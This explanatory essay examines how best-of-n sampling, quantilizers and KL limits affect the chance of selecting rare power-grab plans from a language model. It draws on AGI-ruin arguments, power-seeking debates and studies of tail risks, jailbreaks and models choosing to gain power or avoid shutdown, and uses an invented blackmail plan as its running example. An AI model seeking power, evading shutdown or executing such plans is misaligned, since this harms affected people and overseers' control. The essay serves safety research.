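# Selecting plans from a human-like distribution: how best-of-n sampling, search and refinement reach rare, extreme plans

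## Why does it matter which plans a system samples from?

Developers often get a better answer from a language model by sampling many replies to the same question, ranking them, and showing the user only the best one. This works for computer programs, mathematical proofs, and plans, such as how to enter a market, run a campaign or organise a research project. But the best of a hundred replies is not a typical reply. A model that learned from human writing should seldom answer an ordinary request with a plan to seize power, because people seldom do. Selecting the best reply might leave such plans as rare as they were, make them rarer, or make them common.

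### Plans, samples and scorers

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. Drawing a *sample* means picking the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the text ends. Because of this randomness, asking the same question twice usually produces two different texts.

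A *plan* is a text that describes a sequence of actions meant to bring about some state of the world. The *reference distribution* is the probability distribution over plans before any selection. For a *base model*, a model trained only to predict text, this distribution is a *human-like prior*. Its probabilities come from predicting what people write, so a plan that hardly anyone would write should get a very low probability. Outputs with very low probability make up the *tail*.

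The *scorer* is whatever ranks the samples. It may be a second model that predicts human ratings, a test, a simulator, a human reviewer, or the measured result of trying the plan out. The scorer and the model can come from different sources. For example, a firm can draw plans from a model trained on human writing and rank them by projected revenue alone.

Suppose a ferry company wants to carry more passengers than any rival on its coast within five years, and a planner writes plans for it. Nearly all the samples are what a consultant would suggest, such as newer boats, cheaper fares, a better timetable, or perhaps a merger. One sample in a million is a *power grab*, a plan to gain control over people or institutions that they have not granted and could not easily take back. Here, the plan is to collect compromising material on the harbour board's members, control the board through blackmail,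 and deny every rival a berth. The one-in-a-million rate is made up for the arithmetic.

If the company takes the first plan it draws, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the blackmail plan. If it instead draws a million plans and keeps the one with the top score, that chance depends on the scorer, even though the planner and its prior stay the same. If the scorer is a simulator that forecasts passenger numbers, and a coast without rivals gets the best forecast, the blackmail plan wins whenever it turns up, and the probability that it turns up in a million draws is about 63%. If the scorer is a lawyer who ranks blackmail last, the plan practically never wins, and the company is safer than it was with a single draw. If the scorer ranks plans by something unrelated, such as neat formatting, the chance stays at one in a million.

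### Bensinger's random plan

In April 2023 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, which gives ten reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is a thought experiment about plans, which he defines as sequences of actions, including thoughts and written text, that push the world towards some hard-to-reach state. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. The only thing known about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain that runs at high speed on a computer. He claims that carrying it out would, with very high probability,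 kill all humans.

Bensinger argues that a goal that hard usually requires a great deal of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. For almost any goal, a plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and eliminate threats, which the literature calls convergent instrumental strategies. People are a resource because their bodies, food, water, air and sunlight have other uses, and a threat because, left to themselves, they might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan. Bensinger makes this claim about the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them, and attributes the danger to the task itself. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to an earlier draft on Twitter, called this a terrible framing, because agents that try to achieve goals are exactly what worries him and Bensinger had listed that worry as a misconception.

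Bensinger argues that machine learning is on track to produce things that resemble randomly sampled plans more than the plans of a civilisation of John von Neumanns, his stand-in for peak human cleverness. He includes systems that learn by imitating people. He is not sure such a system would ever be able to build a whole-brain emulation, but if one could, he thinks "a human plus some noise" would not be the best description of it, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a forecaster can model clouds without being a cloud. He concedes in a footnote to the MIRI post that neither the random plans nor the von Neumanns approximate machine-learning systems particularly well. He still holds that people are optimistic about plans because the plans are weak or because human brains made them, and that neither condition will last. Safety would then require machinery that samples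 from a much narrower space of plans that are still strong enough for at least one world-saving task.

In the LessWrong thread under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one commenter accepted that randomly chosen successful plans would be catastrophic but thought the reason uninformative. The shortest plans that work would be something like "run this odd little program on your computers, then do what it says", where the program is an extremely capable AI. The commenter thought this made the argument close to circular, and the space of short successful plans too strange for us to learn much from it about AI in practice. Bensinger answered that this adds a step to the story without changing the conclusion. He also prefers to speak of action sequences rather than programs, because a dangerous program sounds like a caged lion, harmless while contained, whereas a dangerous sequence of actions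 does harm when people carry it out. The ferry company could likewise be harmed by following its planner's recommendations, even though the planner takes no actions itself.

A second, stronger objection in the thread is that there is no reason for lethal plans to dominate a distribution that favours short ones. A plan that first takes over the world might be more likely to succeed, but it may also be much longer than a modest plan that happens to work, and would then get less weight. Lethal plans dominate if the weights also reflect the probability of success, but that amounts to assuming a system that maximises that probability. A system that takes the first plan that seems good enough might or might not pick something dangerous, depending on which plans it tends to consider first.

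### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disputed that conclusions about random plans carry over to trained systems. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little to reduce its errors. Pope denied that SGD does anything like drawing at random from all the settings that give low error. He also argued that human plans are evidence against Bensinger's view, because evolution produced human brains by search, and brains themselves search, yet human plans do not look like random ones. He doubted that a general intelligence could run on principles fundamentally different from the brain's, and thought current methods were converging on the same approach of learning to predict the world, with some reinforcement learning added. His broadest objection was that Bensinger had assumed a pessimistic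 prior over the plans that real learning processes produce, without stating that it was an assumption or arguing for it.

Commenters raised several objections to the paper Pope cited about SGD. One said that even if the paper was right, training would still be random sampling, only with a different bias. Another noted that the result came from a toy model with unusual binary networks. A third pointed to work which found that repeatedly re-initialising a network until it fits the data by luck gives much the same biases as SGD. Pope answered that any process fits the description "random sampling from some prior", so the description settles nothing. Anyone arguing for doom has to state which prior a trained system has and how it differs from the human one. He is right, and anyone who offers reassurance that a system's plans are "human-like" has to be just as specific about what that means.

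A commenter then asked why it should not be enough that the two priors differ, since an arbitrary bias unlike the human one is unlikely to sample the same kinds of plans. Pope replied that humans also differ in their biases without being hopelessly at odds in their values, and that even split-brain patients do not develop alien values. Pope added that training on human data gives networks human-like biases, at least to some degree. Another participant offered a better version of Bensinger's claim, arguing that human biology and culture give the distribution of human plans peculiar features. Large networks lack these features, so their distribution will differ from any person's by far more than two people's differ from each other. This commenter granted that training on human text gave some hope, but put the burden of proof on whoever expects things to go well, whereas Pope had put it on whoever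 claims to know that the prior is bad. Neither gave a rule for deciding who bears the burden, and the thread did not settle the matter.

One commenter described language models as distillations of human thought, which learn from roughly the same data as brains and end up with similar internal functions. Another replied that this argument proves too much, because an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity would also learn to predict human text without thinking like a human. Even if a model has humans somewhere inside it, the reply went on, that does not mean the human part writes the plans. The first commenter conceded that an accurate model of the world is not enough for good behaviour, but held that the training text also contains human plans and value judgements, which the network can absorb. Someone else argued that Bensinger's argument covers only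 the plans a system gives when asked for a way to do X, whereas a user of a pure predictor asks how it predicts a human would do X, which gives a different set of plans. Pope expected that a full treatment would find evidence on both sides, with a small to moderate advantage for the view that brains and networks converge, and unclear implications for safety.

### What selection does to a human-like start

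Nearly all of this concerns the distribution that a system draws from. A commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* pointed out that Pope's reply focuses on what current training methods directly produce, and that Pope gives little thought to how people might combine those products in real systems. Bensinger's side has a similar gap, because he never applies strong selection to a human-like distribution. His thought experiment selects very strongly, keeping only plans that achieve a superhuman goal, but it draws those plans from a distribution over all writable plans.

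The ferry company can run the missing calculation. Let $p$ be the share of power grabs in the reference distribution, $s$ the chance that a power grab achieves the goal, and $r$ the chance that an ordinary plan does. Among the plans that succeed, the share of power grabs is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,r}$$

Suppose $p$ is still one in a million and make the generous assumption that the blackmail plan always works. The share of successful plans that are power grabs then depends on how hard the goal is, even though the prior stays equally human-like. If the goal is to lead on one coast, and one ordinary plan in ten achieves it, about one successful plan in 100,000 is a power grab. If the goal is to become the only ferry operator in the world within a year, ordinary plans might succeed once in ten million tries. Ten million samples would then include about ten power grabs that work and one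 ordinary plan that works, so power grabs would make up 91% of the successes.

Taking the first plan good enough to pass is safer when the bar is low, but it does not remove the risk for hard goals. If "good enough" means that the plan would really achieve the goal, the chance that the first plan to pass is a power grab equals the share given by the formula, which is negligible for the easy goal and 91% for the absurd one. This result depends heavily on $s$. If blackmail plans succeed no more often than ordinary ones, their share among successes stays at one in a million however hard the goal is, so it matters a lot whether human text contains power grabs that would work. Pope could therefore be right that a trained system starts from human-like plans while Bensinger is right about the plans that survive a demanding enough filter.

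This matters because much of the argument about AI risk relies on the claim that most ways of reaching ambitious goals involve gaining power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three ideas that tend to be conflated in this claim: that power would raise the chance of reaching many goals, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

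Whether "most ways" of reaching a goal involve grabbing power depends on how the plans are weighted. If all writable plans are weighted by length, Bensinger may be right that most successful ones grab power. If they are weighted by how likely people are to propose them, bank robberies and blackmailed harbour boards are a tiny share of the total, because scruples like Thorstad's have shaped what people write. These scruples are built into the prior but not into a scorer that counts only money or passengers, so heavy selection by such a scorer can raise the weight of plans that the prior had made rare. How far this goes depends on who or what does the scoring and how many plans there are to choose from, which the general claim about power leaves out. Thorstad similarly objects that the formal theorems on power-seeking assume little or nothing about the people who design the systems. He allows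 that designers may find it difficult to choose the right reward, but wants an argument for that rather than an assumption.

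## How far into the tail does the best of n samples reach?

The ferry company had a 63% chance of drawing its blackmail plan at least once in a million tries. The same calculation works for any number of samples. It also gives an upper limit on the chance that selection picks a rare plan, whatever the scorer rewards.

### Drawing the plan

Suppose a single sample is a power grab with probability $p$. If the $n$ samples are independent, all of them are something else with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one is a power grab is

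$$1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np$$

The inequality holds even when the samples aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Samples that resemble one another usually have a lower chance of including a rare plan than independent ones, and that chance never exceeds $np$. The table uses the same invented rate of one power grab in a million samples. Its second column gives the bits of selection, the base-2 logarithm of $n$, which rise by one each time $n$ doubles.

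| Samples drawn ($n$) | Bits of selection | Chance of drawing a power grab | Ceiling ($np$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 63% | 100% |

While $np$ is small, the chance is nearly equal to the ceiling of $np$, so ten times as many samples means about ten times the risk. As $n$ approaches $1/p$, the chance falls noticeably below the ceiling. If $p$ is one in a million, a million samples contain one power grab on average, but some batches contain two or three, and about 37% contain none.

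### Choosing it

Best-of-n can only return a text that it has drawn, so $np$ is also a ceiling on the chance that it returns a power grab. The same argument covers every single output, so best-of-n makes no output more than $n$ times likelier than it was. (A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, has a similar ceiling of $1/q$.)

How near a plan comes to the ceiling depends on its rank. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the chance that all $n$ score strictly lower leaves the probability that $y$ itself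 wins:

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

This assumes that no two outputs have the same score. The difference $F(y)-F^-(y)$ is then just the original probability $\pi(y)$, and dividing by it gives the density ratio:

$$\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)} = F^{\,n-1} + F^{\,n-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{n-1}$$

The sum has $n$ terms and none exceeds 1, so the ratio is at most $n$. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this sum to estimate density ratios. The estimate needs only an output's rank among fresh samples, which helps when a provider returns texts without their probabilities.

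Heavy selection makes a rare plan more likely only if the scorer ranks it near the very top. For a rare plan, $F$ and $F^-$ are almost equal, and best-of-$n$ multiplies its probability by roughly $n\,u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the share of samples that the plan outscores. A plan that outscores everything becomes nearly $n$ times likelier as long as $np$ is small. A plan that outscores 99% of samples becomes 37 times likelier under best-of-100 but 23 times rarer under best-of-1,000, because about ten of the thousand samples will usually beat it. To get even half of the thousandfold increase, a plan would have to outscore all but about 0.07% of samples. With the lawyer as scorer, the blackmail plan wins only if all $n$ draws are that plan, which has probability $p^n$.

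Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap between generating a right answer and selecting it. They gave 128 competition mathematics problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that is now well behind the frontier. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample was right for 82.9% of the problems, a share they call coverage. With 10,000 samples, coverage was 98.44%. As the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000, the largest gain in accuracy from selecting one answer by majority voting or with a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting, by design, hardly ever picks a rare answer. The reward model could have done better. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to easier problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, which a better scorer could have used to identify right answers.

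For tasks with a proof checker or a test suite, nearly every gain in coverage became a gain in performance. A company that tries plans out and keeps whichever earned most is closer to this case, so its chance of ending up with a rare plan that works is close to its chance of drawing one. Learned scorers make errors, and Schweisthal and colleagues found on grade-school mathematics problems that as $n$ grew, the winner's score kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for beating typical replies, but accept that a large $n$ makes this failure more likely.

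As $n$ grows, the win rate of best-of-$n$ against a single fresh sample also levels off long before its reach into the tail does. Beirami and colleagues prove that this win rate, judged by the scorer's own ranking, is at most $n/(n+1)$, which is 91% for ten samples, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand. Going from a hundred samples to a thousand adds less than one percentage point to the win rate, while the ceiling on the probability of selecting a rare plan rises tenfold. The win rate ignores how large each win is, so a developer may still have good reason to draw the extra samples.

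### Why KL divergence is a poor guide to the tail

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n has moved from the reference distribution by the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new distribution. Its upper bound is

$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from replacing each sample's score by its rank $u$, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ ranks has density $n\,u^{n-1}$, so its KL divergence from a single sample's rank is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over that density. The logarithm of the highest rank averages $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In nats, the bound is 1.4 for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million.

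Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which several earlier papers treated as the exact KL divergence, is only an upper bound, because a single output can take up a whole range of ranks. If a model has two equally likely replies and the scorer prefers one of them, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$ (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when every text is so improbable that $n$ samples hardly ever contain the same one twice, as should be the case for long plans.

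The KL divergence is an average, so it only loosely limits the probability of any one rare plan. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of at most 5.9 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to at most 0.1%. Another method with the same divergence could raise it to about 48%. (Raising an event's probability from $p$ to $Q$ requires a divergence of at least $Q\log\frac{Q}{p} + (1-Q)\log\frac{1-Q}{1-p}$ nats, which is about 5.9 when $p = 10^{-6}$ and $Q = 0.48$.) Knowing only the divergence therefore gives a far weaker guarantee than knowing that the system drew a thousand samples and kept one.

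A gentler variant, soft best-of-n, draws $n$ samples and picks one at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked. The ceiling of $np$ still applies, since the result is one of the $n$ draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this softening reduces the damage from a poor scorer. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that soft best-of-n never diverges more from the reference distribution than its large-$n$ limit does. In that limit, each output's original probability is multiplied by an exponential of its score. So at a fixed degree of softness, extra samples eventually stop moving the system further from its reference.

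### When the risk sits in a few contexts

So far $p$ has been a single number, but a model's probabilities depend on its context, meaning the request and everything else in its input. An average rate of one in a million could mean one in a million in every context. It could also mean that $p$ is 1% in one context in 10,000 and zero in the rest. In such a context, best-of-100 draws at least one power grab with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If the rate were one in a million everywhere, the same chance would take a million samples, or about 20 bits of selection instead of fewer than 7.

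Concentrating the risk does not increase the total. If the company runs best-of-100 once in each of 10,000 contexts, the expected number of runs that draw a power grab is about 1 under the even spread and 0.63 under the uneven one, because a run that draws several power grabs counts only once. But tests are likely to miss the bad context, and the people who work in it face a large risk. A developer who tests 1,000 random contexts with 100 samples each has only about a 6% chance of seeing any power grab. Users also do not encounter contexts at random, since a manager who wants to own every berth on the coast will keep asking about that.

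Results on repeated sampling suggest that such unevenness is normal. In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that the share of problems solved at least once rose for almost every model. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On competitive programming problems, Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. With the same 0.02% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them, so its successes must have come from a few problems that it could solve fairly often. Repeated sampling finds only solutions that the reference distribution produces often enough to appear within the sample budget. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect saw less code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000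 samples.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how success rates must be spread across problems to explain the gains from repeated sampling. For a single problem with success rate $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its negative logarithm shrinks exponentially with $k$. But in Brown and colleagues' data, the average over problems improved much more slowly, and its negative logarithm followed a power law of roughly $a\,k^{-b}$. Hughes and colleagues had found the same in 2024 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, both hold exactly when the problems' single-attempt success rates pile up near zero with a density proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, so that some problems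 are only starting to be solved however large $k$ gets.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreak prompts. Individual problems followed the exponential curve, and the spread of success rates had the predicted shape. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which gave in on every jailbreak prompt within the sampling budget. It therefore had no pile of near-zero success rates, and its average did not follow a power law. On synthetic data with a known exponent $b$, fitting the spread of success rates first and then computing the curve recovered $b$ with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual straight-line fit. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers help create the power law by choosing problems of varied difficulty, so power grabs may not follow one across the requests people really make.

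Safety-trained models show the same unevenness with harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and had a trained judge model grade the replies. For each request, they first took one reply, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then drew 10,000 random samples. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. More sampling could also change how the models ranked. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until the sampling passed 1,000 replies per request, and to more requests after that.

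With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would produce a hit on most requests through false alarms alone. But for 82% of requests in the Olmo result, the judge flagged nothing in 10,000 replies, which would be unlikely if its false-alarm rate were much above two in 100,000, at least on that model's text. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a safe result for one wording is weak evidence that another wording is safe.

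### Forecasting what small tests miss

Testing a system on a thousand requests cannot show directly what will happen over a hundred million, so Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test query, they compute an elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes a query with a 1% chance from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if neither has yet produced the behaviour. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

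Their main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and the base models behind them. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 of them, and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimating the risk is the dangerous kind of error, and their method did so 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve.

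In another test, closer to the ferry company's problem, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set up a model for some job), gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option had the model gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecast of the highest probability of the bad option was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. Forecasts are really needed when no prompt in the test set has pushed that probability above one half, and in those cases the advantage was small, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues warn that such answers may not match what a model does with an open-ended request. They also forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and assumed that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

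None of these forecasts accounts for selection among several replies to the same query. If the scorer ranks the bad reply first, a developer can account for selection by replacing the forecast $p$ with $1-(1-p)^n$, but the result is very sensitive to errors in $p$. A forecast of 1% for the worst context implies that best-of-100 draws the bad reply there 63% of the time. If the true probability is 0.1%, the figure is under 10%, and if it is 10%, the figure is almost 100%.

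Several groups in 2026 developed ways to estimate the rare probabilities themselves, since plain sampling needs thousands of replies to see an event of probability $10^{-4}$ even once or twice. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then sample from that version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, which cancels the bias on average. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples, so about 500 replies were enough for probabilities near $10^{-4}$. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. Its method samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts samples towards unfinished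 texts that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry for the same purpose.

Searching for bad outputs does not provide such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure does not reveal how probable it is. Importance sampling can also be dangerous when the model acts in the world instead of only writing text, because it works by causing many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises this objection and proposes fine-tuning agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst case in deployment.

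Importance sampling also requires knowing what to look for. Angell and colleagues had a judge trained to recognise harmful replies, and they could steer the models along a known internal direction that governs refusal. For plans like the ferry company's, a developer would need a judge that can distinguish a power grab from an aggressive business plan, and a way to make the model write power grabs more often without changing the kinds of power grab it writes.

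## Does limiting the amount of selection limit the risk?

Developers who cannot reliably recognise a power grab cannot measure how rare it is or trust a scorer to rank it low, but they can still choose how strongly the system selects. Best-of-n limits selection because it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, designed an agent around such a limit. MIRI announced her work in *New paper*, where the motivating example is a system that has to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it crashes the market.

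### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's agent, the quantilizer, ranks the plans in the reference distribution by score and keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability. With $q$ = 1%, for example, it keeps the best-scoring plans until their probabilities add up to 1%. It then divides these probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1, and picks a plan at random according to the new probabilities. If a plan had probability $\pi(y)$ before selection, its new probability $Q(y)$ is $\pi(y)/q$ if the agent keeps it and zero if not. A plan that straddles the cutoff is only partly kept, so its new probability is less than $\pi(y)/q$. Therefore $Q(y) \le \pi(y)/q$ for every plan. With $q$ = 1 the agent imitates the reference distribution, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

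Now let $c(y)$ be the harm that a plan does, in any unit, and suppose that it is never negative. The expected harm from the quantilizer is

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{q}\,c(y) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y)$$

So on average the quantilizer does at most $1/q$ times as much harm as a single draw from the reference distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows $c$ in advance. It also holds if the scorer rewards harm, because the proof does not use the scorer.

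Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any method that guarantees the factor $1/q$ for every possible harm function. A developer might want a guarantee this broad because any plan could turn out to be the harmful one. It requires that no plan's probability rise by more than a factor of $1/q$, since otherwise a harm function equal to 1 for that plan and 0 for all others would break the guarantee. Under this cap, the average score is highest when the top-ranked plan gets as much probability as the cap permits, then the next plan, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. A developer who knows something about the harm can do better, for example by vetoing every plan that mentions blackmail.

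Best-of-n with $n = 1/q$ has the same ceiling and therefore the same guarantee. The quantilizer has the highest average score possible under that ceiling, but best-of-n comes close. A 1% quantilizer beats a single fresh sample 99.5% of the time, and best-of-100 does so 99.0% of the time. The two methods treat individual plans differently, though. A plan that outscores 99.5% of samples becomes 100 times more likely under the quantilizer and about 61 times more likely under best-of-100. The quantilizer never picks a plan that outscores only 98% of samples, but best-of-100 makes it about 14 times more likely.

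Picking at random from the best plans lets a developer draw many samples without a matching rise in the upper bound on the risk. Suppose the ferry company draws $N$ plans and picks one at random from the best $k$. The batch contains $Np$ power grabs on average, and each has at most a $1/k$ chance of being picked, so the probability of ending up with one is at most $Np/k$. If the company draws a million plans and keeps the best, it may get the blackmail plan 63% of the time. If it instead picks at random from the best 10,000, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

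### Ten thousand uses

A small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. Suppose one plan in a million from the reference distribution leads to a catastrophe. With $q$ = 1%, the risk per use is at most $10^{-6} / 0.01 = 10^{-4}$. Over 10,000 uses, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as one, in which case the chance of at least one is about 63% if the uses are independent. Ten thousand samples without selection would give an expected 0.01 catastrophes. To keep the limit that low over 10,000 uses, the developer would have to set $q$ = 1, which means not selecting at all.

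These figures are upper bounds, but a quantilizer reaches them whenever the catastrophic plans all score in the top 1%. Any error in the base rate also changes the bound by the same factor. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the upper bound for the same 10,000 uses is ten expected catastrophes, and forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can be off by more than that.

Choosing $q$ is also a practical problem. Lowering it from 1% to 0.5% improves the output a little and at worst doubles a risk that nobody has seen materialise. The next halving can be justified the same way, but ten halvings raise the upper bound on the risk about a thousandfold.

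### Capping the ratio or capping the average

A quantilizer caps the density ratio of every output. Many methods for keeping a system close to its reference distribution limit only the KL divergence, which is the average log of that ratio. Capping the ratio also caps the KL divergence, because an average can't exceed its largest term. If no ratio exceeds $e^{10}$, the KL divergence is at most 10 nats. But limiting the KL divergence does not cap the ratio of each output.

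If no density ratio may exceed $e^{10}$, about 22,000, the probability of the one-in-a-million plan can rise to at most $22{,}000 \times 10^{-6}$, or 2.2%. If the limit is instead a KL divergence of 10 nats, the probability can rise to 76%. The divergence is smallest when everything else is scaled down evenly. In that case, the plan contributes $0.76\log(0.76/10^{-6}) = 10.29$ nats and everything else contributes $0.24\log 0.24 = -0.34$, for a total of 9.95, which is within the limit. The plan has become 760,000 times likelier, but KL divergence averages the logarithms of the density ratios. The plan's logarithm is only 13.5, and the 24% of cases where another plan is chosen bring the average below 10.

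| Budget $B$ (nats) | Highest probability if every density ratio is at most $e^B$ | Highest probability if the KL divergence is at most $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00011% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.00027% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 76% |

The top row is perhaps the most worrying. A KL divergence of only 0.1 nats still allows one rare plan to become 12,000 times as likely. KL can also rank methods misleadingly. A 1% quantilizer has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, and best-of-100 has at most 3.6, although both can make a rare plan up to 100 times as likely.

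Developers still have a good reason to use KL, because they can estimate an average from ordinary samples, whereas the largest density ratio may belong to an output that never appears in a sample. Sampling methods such as best-of-n avoid this difficulty because the way they work caps the ratio, so nobody has to measure it.

A bonus for resembling human behaviour does not cap the amount of selection either. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers methods that pick the action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to demonstrations. Such a method puts all its probability on that one action, however improbable it was to begin with, and when there are very many possible actions its worst case has no limit. The chosen action may well be harmless, but the ratio no longer guarantees this.

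### When harm can be negative

The proof of the bound assumes that harm is never negative. Among the weak points of Taylor's proposal, MIRI lists a case that breaks this assumption, in which the ordinary actions in the reference distribution tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose that half of the ferry company's ordinary plans happen to prevent a collision years later and the other half happen to cause one. The average net harm of the reference distribution is zero, so the bound, which is $1/q$ times that average, is also zero. But if the plans that cause collisions also score higher, perhaps because they use faster boats, a quantilizer with $q$ = 50% picks only those and causes one collision per plan. Counting only the collisions caused makes the inequality true again, but the reference harm is then half a collision per plan, so the bound permits one collision per plan.

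Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden reward, which is whatever the designer values and the score leaves out. He assumes that human demonstrations do tolerably well on the hidden reward, averaging at least some $-k$. If the hidden reward has an upper limit but no lower one, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. When that limit is zero, the guarantee is the quantilizer's average score minus $k/q$. If the hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the score or imitating the demonstrations, and anything in between has a weaker guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Actions with large and unpredictable long-run effects look most like this last case, so quantilizers may have no guarantee on ambitious tasks.

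### When the reference distribution is unsafe

The bound is relative to the reference distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn describes the obvious way to get one, which is to train a model on human text and prompt it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. He points out that the model may instead write as someone who merely thinks he is good, which fits the prompt just as well. Asking for an "extremely capable" person gets better plans but also raises the chance of bad outcomes. As $q$ falls, the samples come from less and less likely authors, who might be the same biologist on his best day, a biologist more able than any now alive, or a deceptive AI posing as one.

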